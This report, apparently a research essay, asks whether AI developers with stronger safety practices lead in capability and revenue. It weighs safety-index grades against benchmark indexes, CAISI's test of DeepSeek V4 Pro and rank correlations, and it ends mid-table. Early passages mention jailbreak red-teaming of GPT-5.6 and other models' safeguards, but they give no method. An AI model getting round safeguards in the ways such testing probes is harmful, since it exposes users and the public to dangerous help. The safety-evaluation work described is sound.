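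Google may have had a reason for the weaker safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model came out in February 2026, months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models whose safeguards held. Google had concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the company's threshold for serious help with biological or chemical weapons, while OpenAI and Anthropic had already decided that their models needed stronger protection. Weak safeguards on a less dangerous model don't necessarily mean less care, provided the developer judged the danger correctly. A fair comparison would relate the strength of the safeguards to what the model could do without them.

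The results also depend on who attacks, and when. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 after the UK government's testers had broken it and OpenAI had repaired it. FAR.AI had also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI earlier in the year, so OpenAI may have learned from that how to resist attacks of this kind. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that skilled attackers find many more jailbreaks than its low-effort method does. No Chinese developer took part.

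Still, a developer can raise a transparency score with paperwork more easily than it can pass a test like this. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and a measure of caution should reflect that kind of effort.

### Why harm is a poor guide

The number of recorded harms depends on more than a developer's caution. If one user in ten million comes to serious harm, a product with a billion users will have 100 cases and a product with ten million users will have one, even if both developers are equally careful. The count also depends on whether victims can sue and whether journalists are looking for cases.

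The harms that most concern these companies' critics are also rare, so a developer could skip every test for biological weapons for years and still have a clean record.

### Four companies that are hard to grade

A useful measure of caution should work even when a company's publications don't match its conduct. A company that spent two months testing each model but published nothing would get an F for Risk Assessment in the AI Safety Index, as if it had tested nothing. Z.ai may be a mild case of this mismatch. It told the Future of Life Institute that more than ten technical staff work on product safety, but it published no assessment of dangerous capabilities.

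The way the index is calculated limits this error. A perfect grade for Risk Assessment would add at most 0.72 to Z.ai's score and bring it to 1.60. With perfect grades, none of the other low-ranked companies would reach Google DeepMind's 2.01 either. Secret testing alone therefore can't explain the gap between the top three and everyone else. But this is true only because testing counts for a sixth of the total, which is a strangely low weight for a measure of caution.

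A company might instead write a 200-page system card, report an alarming result and launch on schedule anyway. It would do well on any rating of documents, and probably in Risk Assessment too, since none of that section's six indicators covers whether a finding changed a release. The index's experts know about this problem, and criticized OpenAI because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI because it has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. If the alarming result was about safeguards, an attack on them could expose such a company.

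Chinese companies have duties that Western ratings can easily miss. Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, registration of algorithms and labels on AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Complying takes effort before release, which counts as caution whatever the motive. But the Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks such as loss of control. Its experts received a summary of Chinese law and still gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for Risk Assessment. Those grades may be fair for tests of catastrophic dangers but understate how much checking these companies do in total, so any measure of caution has to specify which dangers it covers.

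Finally, wealth could confound any comparison of grades with capability, because the same money can pay for chips and for staff who fill in surveys and negotiate with raters. Companies earn credit in the Information Sharing domain for signing voluntary codes and reporting to the G7, and one company turned down Wan and colleagues because its team was too busy to write a report. Money is clearly not enough to earn a high grade, since the much smaller AI21 Labs scored 66 for transparency, compared with 31 for Meta and 14 for xAI.

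### A better measure

A better measure would record what a developer does with each release, starting with the number of days spent on testing. The count would begin when the developer has a version it could release, and include only days on which someone is testing that version or fixing problems the tests found. Otherwise a launch delayed for a marketing campaign would look cautious. The measure should also record when staff begin to use the model widely, because some dangers begin then.

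Another measure is the share of staff and computing power that a developer devotes to finding and reducing dangers. It has to be a share because totals favor large companies. A company with 100 safety researchers among 5,000 employees devotes 2% of its staff to the work, while one with 30 among 300 devotes 10%. These figures are hard to get. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical safety staff they had, Z.ai gave a number, but OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without numbers. Safety work is also hard to define, because the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests overlaps with the training that makes it useful. One workable rule is to count only work that the company would drop if it cared only about usefulness.

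The record would also show how often a finding changed a release. For every serious problem, it would list whether the developer delayed, repaired or restricted the model, or did nothing. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 would count, and so would Anthropic's attempts to reduce the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, if a test result had prompted them. This measure would identify a company that publishes all its findings but releases its models without acting on them. It can't be used alone, because a company that never looks for problems would have no findings to act on.

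Outside testers' access is easier to document. OpenAI and Meta gave testers a version of their models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing results from pre-release testing, and Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what testers found. *Audit Cards* (2025), which reviewed 24 evaluation reports, proposes that every report describe who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A standard format like this would let researchers compare companies directly.

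From 2028, outside auditors will be able to check more of this, because Illinois will require yearly audits in which they see unredacted versions of the documents that the largest developers publish under the state's law.

A researcher should fix the quantities, their weights, the companies and the closing date before finding out who leads. With enough freedom over the weights, a researcher could put Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic first without noticing that a favorite theory had guided the choice. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index doesn't meet this standard and wasn't designed to. The institute chose companies partly by their position on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, so the index mostly leaves out developers that have fallen behind, whether they were cautious or not. Its experts also know which companies are ahead when they assign the grades, which may influence their judgment.

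If a company does not disclose a quantity, researchers can treat it as unknown rather than zero and calculate the ranking twice, once with the lowest plausible value and once with the highest. If two companies change places between the two rankings, there is not enough evidence to rank one above the other.

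## How a lead at the frontier can be measured

Testing the claim also requires knowing which developer is ahead and by how much. For the capability version, people compare test scores, user votes and the length of the tasks a model can finish. For the market version, they look at revenue, usage and valuation. A model can rank first on one measure and be months behind on another, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 was in July 2026.

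### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software faults to repair, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A benchmark can distinguish between models only if its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is far more capable. Most benchmarks also stop being informative within a few years or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right.

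Developers can also raise a score without making a model much more useful. Public test questions can end up in the training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Scores also depend on the instructions, tools and computing power a model gets for each task.

### Indexes that combine benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

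expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities from the scores alone, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

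The same lead can look large on one benchmark and small on another because their slopes differ. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

ECI is often too imprecise to rank the leading companies. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The 90% intervals of even the first and last of these four overlap, running from 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5 and from 151.5 to 163.7 for Muse Spark. The gap to open-weight models is clearer, averaging 8 points, or four months, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

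A single number also doesn't show how models specialize. Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out an earlier version of the method, found that several Claude models did worse on a visual benchmark than their overall capability predicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore lead in the work its customers pay for and still trail in the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also says that the index overestimates models that developers have optimized for benchmarks.

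The other widely quoted index is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current version. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score, according to *AA Intelligence Index* by the machine learning researcher Raschka. A developer's position can depend on which of its models you look up. In August 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44 points, but the smaller V4 Flash scored 50 after an update, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

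The Intelligence Index is unsuitable for comparisons over several years because its evaluations change from version to version. For those comparisons, Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index, which uses the same kind of exam statistics as ECI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to measure lag, the time between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and another model reaching it. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

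On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led this index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The other 29 days are the time since that release, so comparisons between lags should measure each one to the trailing model's release date.

### User votes and task length

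Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. This lets Arena cover tasks that have no single correct result, such as designing a web page. But voters can judge only what they see, so they may choose the better-looking page without noticing a security hole in its code. Many everyday requests are also too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

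METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Most people understand hours more easily than index points, but the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR gave the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 a time horizon of 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The tasks are largely about software, so a time horizon is weak evidence of how well a model does other work, such as legal work.

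Time horizons mostly agree with the indexes. Ho and colleagues could predict them well from benchmark results, and when Epoch launched ECI, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models means closed models can handle tasks about three times as long.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had just released. CAISI used a simpler formula than Epoch's, without slopes. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

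p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. On CAISI's scale for reporting ability, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, a difference that few users would notice. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 10 and 16.

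CAISI then compared V4 Pro with earlier American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only roughly two months old. Even so, DeepSeek estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier.

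The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and doesn't accuse the company of misreporting. But CAISI had committed in advance to its own list of benchmarks, including two held-out ones, which developers can't easily train on because the tasks are not public. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro did badly on both, and on a hacking benchmark. DeepSeek's report had left out all three.

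| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
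| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |

V4 Pro was also cheap for its ability. CAISI compared its costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with a similar price and similar results. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. A lower price could win customers, but it isn't evidence of having the best model.

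### Criticism of the eight-month figure

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks produce nearly all of the gap. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so those three of the nine benchmarks in the table carry half the total weight.

Brand and Lambert questioned some aspect of each of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the full score statistically, which makes that result less certain. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is secret, although the secrecy also makes it hard to train for. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, but that lowered the American results as well. GPT-5.5 has 85% on the leaderboard and 79% in CAISI's table.

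Dropping the three benchmarks wouldn't give a fairer answer, because the other six are now too easy to reveal any large gap between strong models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, comes within ten points of GPT-5.5 on those six.

Brand and Lambert's broader objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget. Developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code, where they may do better. Testing each model in the software that suits it best could narrow or widen the gap. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

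CAISI, which compares the United States with China, is also part of the US government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the gap between the two countries is fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index but growing on CAISI's.

### Public and private tests

An analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that in spring 2026 open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. This split is similar to the one between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's. The analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one.

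The most likely reason is that developers train for public tests, intentionally or not. They may fail to remove test questions from the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its scores improve. Developers of closed models can do the same, but they get more feedback from business customers and probably care less about benchmark scores.

Part of the difference may come from how people run private tests. Several evaluators keep their questions secret by using copies of the Chinese models hosted by other companies instead of the developers' own servers, and these copies sometimes perform slightly worse. CAISI reduced this risk by running V4 Pro itself and checking it against DeepSeek's published result. Some private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, which could exaggerate both the strength of closed models and the lag.

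Public tests probably understate the lag, and private ones may overstate it somewhat. A four-month lag and a nine-month lag can both be accurate measurements of the same models.

### Kimi K3 measured several ways

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its announcement contained almost nothing about risks or precautions, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. If K3 really led the frontier, that would count against the view that only cautious developers get there.

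Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* cited that ranking and reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. But Moonshot said K3 still trailed both models overall.

K3 also beat Fable 5 on a set of four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who assembled the set, say they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products, and say that developers can easily train models to do well on public benchmarks.

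| Measure | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding ranking | First |
| Agent benchmarks chosen by Cloutier and colleagues | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind |
| ECI, early unofficial estimate | About six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Overall judgment of thezvi | At least four months behind, most likely six |

Even the 95-day lag depends on which dates are chosen. Raschka counts to the release of K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised by July 27. If Moonshot met that date exactly, the count starts on April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counting to K3's launch instead would give a lag of 84 days.

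Several observers thought K3's benchmark scores overstated its ability. Moonshot ran all of its tests at maximum effort, so K3 typically used many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, found K3 brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, placed K3 well below the newest leading models at hacking.

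Both indexes that cover many abilities put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 three to six months behind, although it was ahead in one narrow skill and on a small set of public benchmarks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that China had caught up, but these broader measures don't support his claim.

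### Revenue, usage and valuation

Revenue is the most direct measure of a lead in the market, but it can stop tracking capability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that if open models match closed ones at coding, much of the closed companies' business revenue could come to depend on customer relationships, inertia and better products. A capable model can also fail to gain users. Lambert notes that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark results, but few people used it for agents, the fastest-moving part of the market.

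Usage figures usually count tokens. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. But the Fireworks figure is from August, and the market grows quickly. A token from a cheap model also brings in less money, and a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job counts double. Usage still matters for the market version of the claim. Michael Horowitz argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that adoption is the most important part of the competition between the United States and China.

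A company's valuation depends on what investors expect it to earn, so it can change when the company's models haven't. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day after K3 came out, according to thezvi, although Google's models had not changed.

### Models that outsiders can't see

The public rankings leave out models that developers use only internally. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models, and outsiders don't know how much earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. When K3 launched 100 days later, thezvi judged it clearly weaker than Mythos. The Progress Index can't show such a lead until the developer releases the model.

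Comparing models by release date hides more of a careful developer's progress than a less careful one's. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on March 1. One tests its model for four months and releases it on July 1, while the other releases on March 8. In the public record, the careful company will appear almost four months behind, though the two were level. If it had finished its model two months earlier and released it on May 1, it would still appear almost two months behind.

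Companies can wait months to release a trained model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training, which they assume was in mid-February, and the release of Fable 5. Companies use this time to improve the model and prepare the product as well as to test it. Cloutier and colleagues argue that such delays are not new and so can't explain why open models now catch up faster. But a delay can distort the lag on a given date even if it doesn't distort the trend. If Mythos was ready in mid-February, a better model than K3 already existed five months before K3's launch.

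A developer that releases its models immediately can look closer to the frontier than it is. In thezvi's view, this was true of DeepSeek in January 2025, because it released its R1 model as soon as it was usable.

Safeguards can also lower a model's test results directly. K3 did better than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgment in computational biology. Claude Fable 5 refused most of the test's requests, so its score would be a poor measure of how much biology it knows.

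Late releases and refusals both make careful developers look weaker in the public record. If a careful company still leads the rankings, its real lead is probably larger than it appears, unless its rivals are holding back strong models. A less careful company that leads by a few weeks may not have the better model if its more careful rival spends months on testing.

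## Safety grades compared with capability and revenue across companies

Only three companies have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and they are the three with the best safety grades. The table lists the successive leaders, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026. Its last two rows are snapshots from other indexes, one from a September post by Artificial Analysis archived by the newsletter The Code and the other from the Progress Index for December 3. Grades for leaders since November 2025 come from the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index. For earlier leaders, the table lists other publicly visible signs of caution.

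| Date | Leader | Leading models (ECI) | Signs of caution at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (126.2) | System card |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | Safety framework since September 2023 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) | Safety framework |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Safety framework |
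| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) | Safety framework |
| March 31, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 20% from SaferAI, very late model card |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 (147.1) to GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 33% from SaferAI |
| November 18, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Safety grade 2.08, third of eight |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) to GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Safety grade 2.31, second of eight |
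| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Safety grade 2.66, first of nine |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index | First and second of nine |
| December 3, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 on the Progress Index | First of nine |

OpenAI led the frontier for 1,020 (81%) of the 1,267 days up to September 1, 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google DeepMind for 3%. The company with the best safety grades has therefore not usually led. GPT-4 accounts for about a third of OpenAI's total, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for even a third as long as GPT-4 did.

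Some of these leads are too small to be reliable. Claude 3 Opus is 0.3 points above GPT-4, whose 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Outside the group, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 1.0 point behind the leader in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind in July 2025. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so either model may have been the best available for a few weeks.

Claude Fable 5's lead was also interrupted. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days of its release, citing national security. Until it returned, the best publicly available model was probably GPT-5.5 Pro, which is 0.8 points behind.

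### The rank correlation in June 2026

A comparison of the two rankings from top to bottom brings in the other six graded companies. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The coefficient ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If carelessness were the main reason companies led, ρ would be negative.

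The table uses each company's best model released by June 3, 2026, the day the institute stopped collecting evidence for its grades.

| Company | Safety rank | Best model (ECI) | Capability rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | Muse Spark (152.6) | 5 | −1 | 1 |
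| Z.ai | 5 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 7 | Grok 4.20 (152.1) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.2) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | Mistral Medium 3.5 (142.5) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 72/720 = 0.90

Two unrelated rankings of nine companies would have a correlation coefficient of 0.7 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. A coefficient below about 0.7 therefore can't be distinguished from chance, but the observed 0.90 is well above that. The more cautious companies had the more capable models, which is the opposite of what the claim would suggest if the companies were otherwise alike.

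The result doesn't depend much on which parts of the safety grade one counts. Risk Assessment alone, the domain closest to caution, gives a coefficient of about 0.85. Small revisions to the capability scores, which Epoch AI re-estimates whenever it adds results, also make little difference. An earlier version of its data had Muse Spark ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, and swapping those two would raise the coefficient to 0.93.

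Ranks don't show the distances between companies, though. In June, Google DeepMind was 7.1 points behind OpenAI on capability but only 5.4 ahead of DeepSeek. The three companies with the best safety grades are a fairly distinct group on safety, but on capability two of them are ahead and Google DeepMind is close to the rest.

Mistral objected to the grades, telling Axios that the index penalizes open models because businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. If the graders did mark openness down, part of the correlation would reflect the gap between closed and open-weight models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its worries. A strict panel could lower every company's grade without changing the order. But the index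 also gives credit to companies whose leaders talk publicly about extreme risks, which could favor a company like Anthropic whether or not it tests more.

The pattern is less clear when capability is measured by user votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Arena's scores for March 2026, when Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The eight-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, which had a D for safety, means that users would prefer Anthropic's model about 51% of the time, so they rated the two about equally.

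### Later data, and how much depends on three companies

The same calculation can be done for two other dates. The first row below uses grades from the Winter 2025 edition of the index, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until November 8, 2025. The other rows use the Summer 2026 grades.

| Capability data | Companies graded | ρ, all companies | ρ without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
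|---|---|---|---|
| November 8, 2025 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| June 3, 2026 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| September 1, 2026 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

With all companies included, the coefficient is high enough each time to be unlikely by chance, though only just in November and September. It is never high enough when the top three are excluded. With six companies, it would have to be at least about 0.89, and with five, the match would have to be perfect.

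By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were first, second and third on both lists. Below them, the order for capability was Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai and Mistral. The squared differences add up to 30, all of it from companies outside the top three:

- All nine companies: ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) / 720 = 0.75
- Without the top three: ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) / (6 × 35) = 0.14

Even that 0.14 depends on Mistral, which is last on both lists. The institute wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which presumably helped Mistral get in. With Mistral also excluded, the coefficient for the remaining five companies was 0.5 in June and −0.5 in September. The companies are not known to have become more or less cautious in that time, but DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba all released new models over the summer. DeepSeek's score rose by 5.9 points, as much as the frontier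 has typically gained in five months.

The evidence therefore supports a contrast between two groups of companies more than a steady relationship between safety grades and capability. The companies in one group test thoroughly and usually have the best models. Among the others, a better safety grade doesn't predict a better model.

The September figure is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within two points of one another, less than the margin of error on any of their scores. DeepSeek was 0.02 points ahead of Meta, and if the two changed places, the coefficient would rise from 0.75 to 0.82. If Google DeepMind were last among the five, the coefficient would fall to 0.53. Epoch AI sees signs that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, so DeepSeek's score may be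 too high. Correcting for that would raise the coefficient slightly.

Test results for models released after August are less complete. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, placing Meta third among companies, ahead of Google. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A much narrower test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, has AI agents prepare tax work from client records. Among the graded companies, Anthropic came first, followed by Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. If Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral rank below them, the coefficient is between 0.53 and 0.67, depending on the order of those three, which is too low to distinguish from chance. One company's tax test shouldn't outweigh an index of many benchmarks, but it shows that xAI and Meta can beat OpenAI at some commercially valuable work.

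### The missing company

The institute did not grade Moonshot, the maker of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. It chose its companies partly from Arena's leaderboard of April 11, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 nine days later. By the end of the month, Kimi K2.6 was tied for best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index with a model from Xiaomi, which was also ungraded, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The institute kept DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the companies were chosen.

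Leaving out Moonshot hardly mattered in June, when its K2.6 model would have ranked seventh of ten. But it matters for the September figure, where Moonshot would have ranked third because Kimi K3's ECI of 157.3 was just above that of Google's best model at that date. K3's launch announcement contained almost nothing about risks, and Moonshot would probably have received a low safety grade.

If Moonshot's grade had been just above Z.ai's, the September coefficient for ten companies would be 0.75, the same as without Moonshot. If Moonshot had come last, the coefficient would be 0.48, below the significance threshold of about 0.65 for ten companies. Omitting Moonshot may therefore make caution and capability look more closely linked than they are. Adding one strong company with poor safety practices could make the correlation statistically insignificant, even though Anthropic and OpenAI would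 still be more than four points ahead of that company.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. All three Chinese companies in the index also have low grades. A ranking that includes companies from both countries therefore partly reflects this gap in capability, whatever its cause.

### Revenue and what buyers pay for

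The alternatives to revenue are weak measures of market position. A count of business customers gives a two-person firm the same weight as a bank, and a private company's valuation can be months old because it usually dates from its last funding round. Google is hard to include because its parent company's revenue and share price depend mostly on advertising.

Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic had added almost all of that since releasing its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, so the two companies with the best safety grades also dominate the market for the most capable models. They keep their detailed estimates for the two companies in a separate financial model. There is no point in calculating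 a correlation coefficient for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone. Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so revenue would match the safety ranking exactly one time in six by chance.

Anthropic succeeded commercially without having the best benchmark scores. OpenAI and Google took turns at the top of the leaderboards in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic rarely competed for first place. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 did better on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Users still preferred Anthropic's product because Anthropic had put more work into the software around the model. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is a clear case of a company giving up income because of its limits on use, but the contract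 was too small a part of Anthropic's business to show what such limits cost in general.

Usage figures, however, show that a less cautious developer can win a lot of business. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) names their makers as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The institute gave DeepSeek an F and Z.ai a D-, and did not grade the other three. OpenRouter's figures overstate the five companies' share of the whole market because they leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

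Prices explain how both can be true. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the average cost of a task in its tests:

| Model | Developer | Developer's safety grade | Cost per task | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 2.28 | $0.21 | 156.2 |
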